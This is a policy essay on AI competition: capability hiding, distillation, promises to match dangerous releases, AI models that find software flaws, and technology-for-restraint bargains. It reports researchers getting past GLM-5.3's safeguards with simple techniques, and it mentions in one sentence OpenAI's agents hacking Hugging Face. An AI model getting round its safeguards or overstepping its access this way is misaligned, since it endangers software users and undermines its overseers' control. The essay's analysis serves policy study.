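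Observers can often tell whether a developer fears copying or is concerned about safety by what it hides. A company worried about misuse can announce a capability while restricting who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave access only to a small number of organizations, as R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts. A matcher could have learned from the announcement alone that there was a capability to match. A company that feared a matching release would have kept the model secret.

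Anthropic has also slowed down publicly. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if progress on safety falls short. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

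A company that only wanted to avoid being copied would have little reason to give its competitors six weeks, so these steps fit a safety motive better. Securing the weights fits either motive, because it keeps the model from both criminals and competitors.

Anthropic's motive for its redactions is harder to judge. The company let METR publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers." Withholding it could slow a dangerous race, and it also protects Anthropic's lead.

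A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the information highly commercially sensitive and accepting that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

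Members of Parliament don't build AI models, so a confidential copy would help competitors only if it leaked. If Anthropic still refuses, it will need a reason beyond not wanting to publish the details.

### Distillation

Selling access to a model also exposes it to distillation, in which a matcher could catch up sooner by training its own model on the outputs. In the earlier example, cutting the lag from 120 days to 90 made hiding throughout more profitable than selling immediately. Hiding prevents distillation because nobody outside the company can collect the outputs.

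*Secrecy and Patents* explains that trade-secret law doesn't protect a secret that someone else discovers independently or by reverse engineering, so developers also use contracts and technical barriers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

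The dispute is now partly between governments. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July. In the same report, an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

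If the US official is right, recent open models have short lags partly because American companies sell access to their best models. The lags would grow if the companies hid those models instead. A matcher that relied on distillation would then fail to match the capabilities its rival most wanted to hide.

### Lobbying against open weights

A rival would have less need to hide if the law stopped the matcher from releasing anything. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Amodei argued that once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse.

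David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who said that closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules presented as safety measures protect the largest companies from competition. The R Street Institute, which supports open models, also objects to rules that favor incumbents. It adds that limiting access to American models sends users to Chinese ones, such as GLM 5.2, which it says nearly equaled the leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

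A spokesperson for OpenAI, which had released gpt-oss, told Axios that advances in Chinese open models were "not an argument against openness." The company wanted a national framework for evaluating models but had not explained how it would treat open ones.

Amodei's argument could be right even though closed developers would profit from restrictions on open models. The charge that such rules protect incumbents is strongest when they restrict open models regardless of their capabilities. For example, supporters of open models warn, according to Axios, that treating distillation as theft could also restrict models whose developers never used it. The charge is weaker against tests that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version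 without those provisions.

A ban on releasing dangerous open models would undermine a private matcher's threat for the capabilities that most need deterring. A government could exempt its own matching releases, but it would have to defend making releases that it had told everyone else were too dangerous.

### Making the trigger visible

Regular testing would limit how long a rival could hide a capability. In the earlier example, if tests took place every six months, a rival that reached the capability just after one test could use it privately for 180 days, then sell it during the next 90 days before the matching open release. It would earn $1,440 million, barely more than the $1,400 million it spent. With monthly tests, it would earn at most $990 million and lose money.

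The tests would have to cover models that a company never plans to sell. In *USA: Anthropic*, an exchange between Reed and Elmore (2026), the British government told Parliament that its AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before deployment. A company that uses a model only for its own research could avoid a test tied to public release.

Outside evaluators already see some private models. METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had given METR researchers the same access to its systems as employees, and raises questions about independence.

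An evaluator may know that a rival has reached the trigger but not be free to announce it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy under which only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model's capabilities, and they refer to the model only by codename. But the November assessment suggests a workable compromise, in which Anthropic kept the evidence private and METR published its conclusions, including how far they depended on redacted information. A matcher would need only a public yes or no on an agreed test.

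Choosing the threshold is harder. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the company's risk report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a factor of 2 had been the trigger for a matching release, a matcher relying on the public statement would have done nothing. A rival has a strong reason to report a figure just below the threshold, so an evaluator should decide whether the rival has crossed it.

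Developers now invite evaluators voluntarily, but a promise of matching release would discourage them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms can benefit from letting an evaluator such as METR reveal their progress, because each can then trust the other to hold back. A developer facing a matcher would not get this benefit, and if the evaluator found a dangerous capability, the matcher would release a free equivalent. The law, or perhaps the developer's investors, would therefore probably have to require the tests.

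Laws on reporting are still limited. After OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) contains the letter). Even a strict duty to report incidents would not reveal a capability that had not caused one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, goes further and requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so they could alert a state acting as matcher but not a private matcher.

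Employees could reveal capabilities that a company hides. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking or serious danger, and keeping a profitable model private is not in itself either of these. If the law required companies to report capabilities, employees who revealed a hidden one would be reporting a violation. A company could still limit how many people knew about the model. A matcher would also need an evaluator to check an employee's claim before spending heavily or releasing something dangerous in response.

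A matcher could also remove its rivals' reason to hide their capabilities by publishing on a fixed schedule, regardless of what they have built. But it might then release capabilities that no rival would ever have built, and a secretive rival could use everything it published, as Celera did with the public genome data.

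## Whether anyone would release a dangerous capability: AI that finds software flaws

A rival may build a dangerous capability in full view if it thinks the matcher will not dare to release an equivalent. In 2026 several developers had to decide whether to publicly release AI that finds software flaws, which is one such capability.

### Restricted models and open ones

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to steal data or take control of a computer. Whoever finds the flaw first can repair it or exploit it, so an AI model that finds flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers.

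In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted trusted defenders to have a head start.

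OpenAI could have answered with an open release, since its GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in ability that April. TPI Media Group reported that OpenAI instead limited its cybersecurity model to a few partners. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it might not have released even a harmless model openly.

Open-weight models came close to matching closed ones within months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On simulated attacks against a whole network, it did about as well as models released nearly seven months before it. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for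 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also put GLM-5.2 level with a closed model four months older.

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find flaws. In August it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks of testing and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 found known flaws slightly more often than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, scoring 84.5 percent against 83.8. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 percent against 78.0, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind the closed frontier overall. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)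 puts it level with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier, in June.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

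Z.ai and Moonshot had not promised to match, but their releases show that some developers will publish models about as capable as those their competitors have restricted as too dangerous.

### What happened to the flaws

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the limit on progress had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and repairing them. According to Openwall (2026), Anthropic's public dashboard showed on the same day that the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose maintainers had repaired 97 of them.

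The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's ledger by early November and only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

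These figures make the repair rate look worse than it was, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) puts the number of flaws reported but not marked as fixed at 4,866, so by that count maintainers had repaired about 4 percent of what they received. KIberblick notes in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. Mozilla alone used Mythos Preview to repair 271 flaws in Firefox, more than the whole ledger marks as fixed.

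VulnCheck found 442 entries in the public catalog of flaws that credit Anthropic, and knew of attackers using two of them. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about what attackers find with their own models. In October a wave of critical flaws in popular software became known, which some called "Black October." This was about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but defenders were also searching much harder by then, so the timing doesn't show that open models caused the wave.

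### The credibility test

Once the rival has the capability, the matcher will release an equivalent only if

B > R + cH.

B is what the matcher gains by ending the rival's advantage, and R is the revenue it gives up by releasing. H is the harm the release would add, and c is the share of that harm the matcher takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

A matcher with a B of 50 and an R of 10 that counts half of the harm would release a capability that does harm of 20, because R plus half the harm is 20, which is less than B. If the harm were 100, the sum would be 60 and it would refuse. The threat stops being believable at a harm of 80, so it fails for the capabilities that outsiders would most like to deter. The exception is a matcher whose own gain rises with the danger. For example, a government might badly want to end a hostile state's monopoly on a powerful weapon.

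Z.ai had less to lose from an open release than OpenAI did. Z.ai was behind, charged little and could win customers and investors with an open model, while OpenAI would have given away something it could sell. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that it gave some weight to the harm. A releaser that profits from complementary products, as Merck did with gene data, also has a low R, but this doesn't reduce H. The most believable matcher loses little by releasing and doesn't care much about the victims.

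The rival has to estimate how likely the matcher is to follow through. For example, a capability might cost 60 to develop and earn 100 if nobody matches it or 30 if somebody does. If q is the chance of release, the rival expects to earn 100 − 70q, which is less than the development cost of 60 only if q is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

A more dangerous capability lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of release. Suppose the matcher would gain 40 from release after lost revenue, and the rival is unsure how much harm the matcher will count against releasing. If the rival thinks any amount from 0 to 50 is equally likely, it puts the chance of release at 80 percent and stays out. If the range is 0 to 100, the chance drops to 40 percent and the rival invests. The threat deters the rival only if the top of the range is below 70.

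### What a failed promise costs

Even a promise that the matcher is certain to keep can do more harm than good. Suppose the capability does 10 units of harm if only the rival has it and 40 if it is public, and the rival has an 80 percent chance of developing it if nobody makes a promise.

| Chance that the rival develops the capability | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 80%, with no promise | 8 |
| 40%, with a promise certain to be kept | 16 |
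| 20%, with a promise certain to be kept | 8 |
| 10%, with a promise certain to be kept | 4 |

Each failure does four times as much damage, so halving the chance of development still doubles the expected harm. The promise helps only if it cuts the chance to less than a quarter of what it was. In general, the chance must fall by a larger factor than the damage from each failure rises.

A less certain promise does less damage when it fails to deter. If the matcher follows through 60 percent of the time, the average harm from a failure is 28 instead of 40, and the promise helps if it cuts the chance of development to below about 36 percent of its original level. A 60 percent chance of release would also be enough to deter the rival in the earlier example. But the matcher would have to know the rival's finances very well to choose such a figure. If the rival expected to earn 110 instead of 100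 without a match, the chance of release would have to be above 62.5 percent to deter it.

### A head start for defenders

Who has a capability affects how much worse public release is than private possession. *The Oracle's Gambit* models this for AI that finds software flaws, as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender has a new AI model before the attacker gets it. It can also release the model to both at once or withhold it from both.

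The defender has to find each flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it. Users then install the repair over about nine weeks, a figure based on how long software companies take to deal with known flaws. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backward from a repair that some users have not yet installed. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on its AI model.

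Nobody can observe these chances directly, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a defensive specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read published test results and estimated the chances for five AI models. On average, they put the weekly chance of building an attack at 14 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 percent with Mythos Preview. Their average estimate for writing a repair rose less, from 24 to 31 percent.

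The table shows the average time each side takes per flaw, calculated from these estimates. It excludes attacks based on repairs.

| Who has Mythos Preview (the others have Opus 4.6) | Weeks until the attack is ready | Weeks until the repair ships |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Only the attacker | 7.1 | 13.2 |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up the defender by three weeks and the attacker by more than four and a half. Giving it only to the defender lets it release the repair before the attack is ready. In the full game with two flaws, the lab's best choice for Mythos Preview is to give the defender a head start of 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces the defender's losses by about a quarter and the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

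The researchers then redrew the estimates 150 times for each of four model upgrades, to allow for disagreement among the simulated experts. A head start remained the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of draws, most often for the upgrade to Mythos Preview.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of weeks. The researchers themselves chose how much the lab loses by waiting, and a larger loss shortens the best head start. With one flaw instead of two, the typical best head start for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks. The five simulated experts may also make the same mistakes, since they were all the same AI model.

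The model has only one lab, so no competitor can shorten the head start. In reality, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A matcher that released a true equivalent after 13 weeks would have removed almost half of the 24-week head start.

In the last row of the table, the rival is itself the attacker, such as an intelligence agency that breaks into other countries' systems, and it is ready to attack six weeks before the repair. A public release would shorten that gap to about three weeks. It would also give every other attacker the capability, but if the rival was the main danger, it could still reduce the total harm, and the matcher would have little reason to break its promise. With a rival like Anthropic, which gave its model to defenders, a release would be more likely to increase the harm, so the matcher would have more reason to break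 its promise.

### The case for wide access

Restricting a model to 200 organizations leaves out most software maintainers. AISI notes that an organization can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, which matters to a hospital or bank checking private code. Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid about $15 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6 with GLM-5.2. Defenders have to check all their software repeatedly, so price limits how much they can do.

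In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert had seen little public evidence of greater harm. He argued that a leaked Mythos would have caused more break-ins by speeding up existing trends. By the end of October, after the wave of critical flaws, he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might understate a costly and turbulent adjustment.

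Tests of Kimi K3 had also seemed reassuring, but evidence that an open model is harmless can quickly go out of date. In July, British and American government evaluators gave Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved building attacks, and it never achieved the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. CAISI gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32 percent on this test, but GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent in Z.ai's testing the following month.

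A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments can't keep models that find software flaws from criminals, so they should concentrate on securing their own systems. This is a good reason to prepare for open models but a weaker one for releasing them sooner, because a few extra months in which only defenders have the capability still have some value, even if everyone will have it eventually.

How quickly people can repair the flaws they find also limits the benefit of wide access. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the results depended most on how quickly defenders could write and test repairs. Anthropic's ledger suggests that open-source maintainers already had too little capacity for this work, and a free model that finds more flaws would add to their backlog. Flaws also remain dangerous after a repair is published. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working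 exploits*, found that an open-weight model could exploit flaws before the published repairs reached users.

A promise to publish only repairs would be easier to believe than a promise to release the model, because keeping it would do much less harm. It would work best against a rival that planned to exploit flaws or sell them to spies, and would do little to deter one that sold flaw-finding as a service. The matcher would have to pay for maintainers' time as well as for AI.

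### Ways to bind the matcher

A matcher that expects to back out can try to commit itself in advance, for example by signing a contract to pay a penalty if it does not release. In the credibility test, the penalty counts as an extra benefit of releasing. The matcher with a B of 50 and costs of 60 would follow through if the penalty were more than 10. With harm of 400, its costs would be 210 and the penalty would have to exceed 160.

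Both sides can agree to cancel a contract, which weakens the threat of release. If a charity funds the matcher to make the world safer, neither will want the release once deterrence has failed, and the rival can predict this. The contract is harder to cancel if the penalty goes to someone who wants the release, such as the rival's customers. Even then, courts generally won't enforce a promise to do something illegal, so a law against publishing the model would free the matcher from its obligation.

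The matcher could delegate the decision to an agent who counts only a tenth of the harm. Such an agent will release at a harm of 100, because they count the total downside as only 20. But an agent chosen for caring little about victims may also release when the matcher never intended a release. A panel that decides only whether the rival has reached the trigger, with no authority to weigh the consequences, would be safer. Its members would still have consciences, though, and could find reasons to doubt the evidence.

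With escrow, an outside agent holds the model's weights and publishes them when an evaluator confirms the trigger. Some software companies already deposit their source code this way, so that customers can get it if the company fails. Escrow would cut a matcher's lag to days and prove to the rival that an equivalent model exists.

However, the matcher has to build the dangerous capability first to deposit an equivalent in time. In the earlier example, a deposit with a 10 percent chance of leaking would add 4 to the expected harm even if the rival was completely deterred. The promise would then have to cut the chance of development from 80 percent to about 11 percent, instead of 20 percent. And if the matcher had the capability before anyone else, it would have created the danger it wanted to prevent.

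A matcher that expects to make more promises benefits from a reputation for keeping them. It can build one by matching harmless capabilities, but a rival learns from this only that the matcher will release when little is at stake. In a preliminary model of two competing developers, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) finds that voluntary promises to delay a release can last if each developer can see when the other breaks them. A broken promise to delay is visible because the model is released, but a matcher breaks its promise by releasing nothing, and can claim for months that its equivalent isn't ready.

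### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases something equally dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy had a similar provision, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the danger.

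Qi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its main commitment to pause if safety measures fell behind capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors carried on "wouldn't actually help anyone".

These provisions rest on marginal risk, the harm that one more release adds to what is already possible. H in the credibility test is the same quantity. Once a comparable open model exists, H is small, so a matcher can keep its promise without adding much harm. But by then the rival has already lost most of its exclusive profit, and another release takes little more from it. A release would reduce the rival's profit most when only the rival has the capability, which is also when it would add the most harm.

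A matching release could also lead other developers to relax their safeguards. Once anyone can download an equivalent, a closed developer can argue that refusing dangerous requests protects nobody. Small increases in accepted risk can also compound. If each of ten developers in turn accepts 5 percent more risk than the last, the tenth accepts about 63 percent more than the starting level. Measuring every release against a fixed starting point would prevent this, but it would hold careful developers to a standard that careless ones ignore.

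### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Bostrom and two other philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can take an action alone, the person most optimistic about it decides for everyone. The action may then happen even if most of them correctly judge it harmful and none of them has bad intentions.

Suppose five developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that release would do more good than harm. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases the model is 67 percent. If at least three of the five had to agree to release it, the chance would be about 6 percent.

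The curse makes the threat more believable. The rival in the earlier example stays out if it thinks the chance of release is above 57 percent, so five developers who would each probably refuse are enough to deter it. Requiring them to agree would prevent most mistaken releases but also remove the threat. Anyone who organizes matchers therefore has to choose between preventing mistakes and deterring rivals, and the earlier arithmetic on failed promises suggests that agreement matters more as the capability becomes more dangerous.

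Waiting is valuable because a developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but cannot recall the weights after a release. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 50 and is equally likely to cause harm of 0 or 80. Releasing at once is worth 10 on average. If the developer first spends a month finding out how much harm the release would cause, and the delay reduces the benefit to 40, it can then release the model only if the harm is 0, which raises the average value to 20.

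Z.ai's two weeks of testing gave it a small chance to learn something before it lost control of the model. A matcher with a strict deadline gives up that chance unless its promise allows time for tests and lets bad results cancel the release. But if bad results can cancel the release, a rival that expects them will ignore the promise.

False alarms also do more harm when a matcher acts on them than when a developer with an ordinary safety policy does. The Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments recommends a buffer, so that safeguards apply when tests suggest a dangerous capability is near. If the tests are wrong, the developer loses some time. A matcher that used the same buffer could publish a dangerous capability before its rival, or anyone else, had built it. It should instead wait until an evaluator confirms that the rival has the capability, even though this gives the rival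 longer to profit.

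## Sharing technology in return for restraint

A state that is ahead in AI could also share some of its discoveries with a competitor if the competitor agreed to give up the most dangerous research. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when both sides would keep such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and checks that they are not building weapons.

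A simple promise to slow down may not last. In Gan's model of racing labs, if all the labs pledged to keep to a slower pace, each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about two firms that can respond to each other. But when the danger is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable in their model, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Trading technology for restraint gives each side a further reason to keep its word, because a side that breaks the deal loses what the other was providing.

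### The leader and the laggard

In the model, one state (the leader) starts ahead of the other (the laggard). In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. A discovery is worth twice as much to a state that has it alone as to one that shares it. Any new discovery at the frontier could turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. After that breakthrough, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser bears a cost.

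Research also causes accidents, and each accident harms both states. The risk comes from trying out new technology, so a state avoids that risk when it receives technology its competitor has already tested.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the breakthrough for itself. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard starts doing research, the bargain ends for good and they go back to competing.

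In one example, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. If only the leader does research, the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average. Each period of research costs the state doing it 1 and causes every state an average of 0.25 in accident damage. By not doing research for 25 periods, the laggard saves 25, and each state avoids about 6 in damage from the laggard's accidents. The laggard's knowledge grows about as fast as it would have from its own research, but it gives up any chance of winning the race.

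### Why the gap matters

Stafford and Trager find that a large lead makes a race easiest to prevent only if everyday discoveries are worth little enough compared with the damage from accidents. In that case, a distant laggard either gives up on its own or accepts a bargain that the leader offers to avoid the laggard's accidents.

If everyday discoveries are worth more, the laggard will keep doing research however far behind it is. When the prize for the breakthrough is also large, a bargain may be possible only if the gap between the laggard and the leader is neither too small nor too large, a pattern called the Goldilocks effect.

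A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Winning the race instead of losing it is worth 100 to each state. The laggard saves 20 by accepting the leader's discoveries instead of making its own. The leader would gain 10 by keeping its discoveries to itself, even after subtracting the damage from the laggard's accidents.

| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Value of that chance to the laggard, and its cost to the leader | Outcome |
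|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | The laggard prefers to race |
| 15% | 15 | Both keep the bargain |
| 5% | 5 | The leader prefers to stop sharing |

The bargain holds only if the laggard's chance of winning is between 10 and 20 percent. If winning were worth 15 instead of 100, the laggard would always accept the bargain, because even a 50 percent chance of winning would be worth only 7.5. But the leader would lose at most 7.5 by letting the laggard race, so it would never share. A larger prize can therefore make a bargain possible, because the leader stands to lose more from a race.

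In the draft's example, both states keep the bargain only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 per period to 1, the bargain fails at every gap. They found the Goldilocks effect partly by numerical calculation, so the general pattern deserves more weight than the exact gaps.

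*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also expects states' incentives to sign an agreement to depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, host Sebastian Mallaby puts China three to six months behind the United States. His guest Chris McGuire, who worked on chip export controls in the Biden administration, expects the controls to hold China back more as AI models need more chips. If he is right, the United States could eventually have too little to fear from China to offer it a bargain.

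### Why cash may not work

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the leader would keep making discoveries, so the gap would grow and the laggard would become less of a threat.

Suppose the laggard starts one step behind and would give up without payment if it fell four steps behind. Once the gap reaches four, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and returns to racing at three steps, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying at three. The same reasoning then applies at two steps and at one, so they never make the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

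Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the gap constant. The laggard is always close enough to resume racing, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

Cash does work in some versions of the model, including some where sharing technology doesn't. If discoveries are rare, for example, the laggard can expect payments to last so long that it matters little that they eventually end. Sharing works better when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far away.

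The leader could also let the laggard use its AI models through its own servers. This is more like paying cash, because the laggard doesn't learn how to build the models and so falls further behind, unless it can catch up through distillation.

### When one side can't see the other

Stafford and Trager also study what happens if the laggard can do research in secret. While it hides its research, it can't openly use what it has found, and any accident would expose it. Cheating is sometimes still worthwhile, and then the leader refuses to share from the start. But if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard does better by accepting the leader's technology and saving its money.

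In another version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises to share one on fixed dates. The deal can fail through bad luck. Suppose the leader is one discovery ahead, has a 20 percent chance of a new one each month and owes one every five months. It can make the first transfer from its existing lead, but there is about an 11 percent chance that it will find nothing in the first ten months and miss the second. The laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the bargain collapses. A leader that started three discoveries ahead could make three transfers before it needed a new discovery, and would have about a 1 percent chance of missing the fourth.

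Each version hides only one side's actions, so neither shows whether a bargain could survive if both sides were hiding something.

Monitoring may also become harder over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop advancing AI but continue safety research. In an illustrative calibration, the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years it could catch up in less than six months. The leader would then have less time to respond, so deterring cheating would take more monitoring. After about 19 months, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Verified commitments by both countries to safety research extend this limit to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32.

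This result conflicts with the case for sharing technology. A laggard that can quickly resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep sharing, but it also leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

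### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager compare their model with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should prohibit transferring nuclear weapons technology to states without such weapons. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between five countries with nuclear weapons and everyone else. The objectors included several countries that US intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a weapon within ten years.

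The two superpowers therefore added guarantees of help with civilian nuclear technology. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. States without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA inspections. The UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968.

These events fit the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to building weapons, and most of the others accepted because they were not so close. However, nuclear weapons already existed, so the treaty could only limit how many states had them.

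About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Five of the nine already had them when the treaty was written, so only four of the other 35 or so capable countries have them. This number alone doesn't show that the treaty worked, because some countries relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection and others may never have wanted the weapons.

Scholars also disagree about whether the treaty was a trade. Dane Swango argues that the United States, when it ratified the treaty, was not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that states without nuclear weapons would not have joined without a promise of civilian help. Swango's own account supports this reply, since it describes these states demanding something in exchange for joining.

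A more serious objection is that civilian help may have spread knowledge useful for building weapons. Several studies found that states that received such help were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. One of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons program. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most suppliers helped only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some countries to join.

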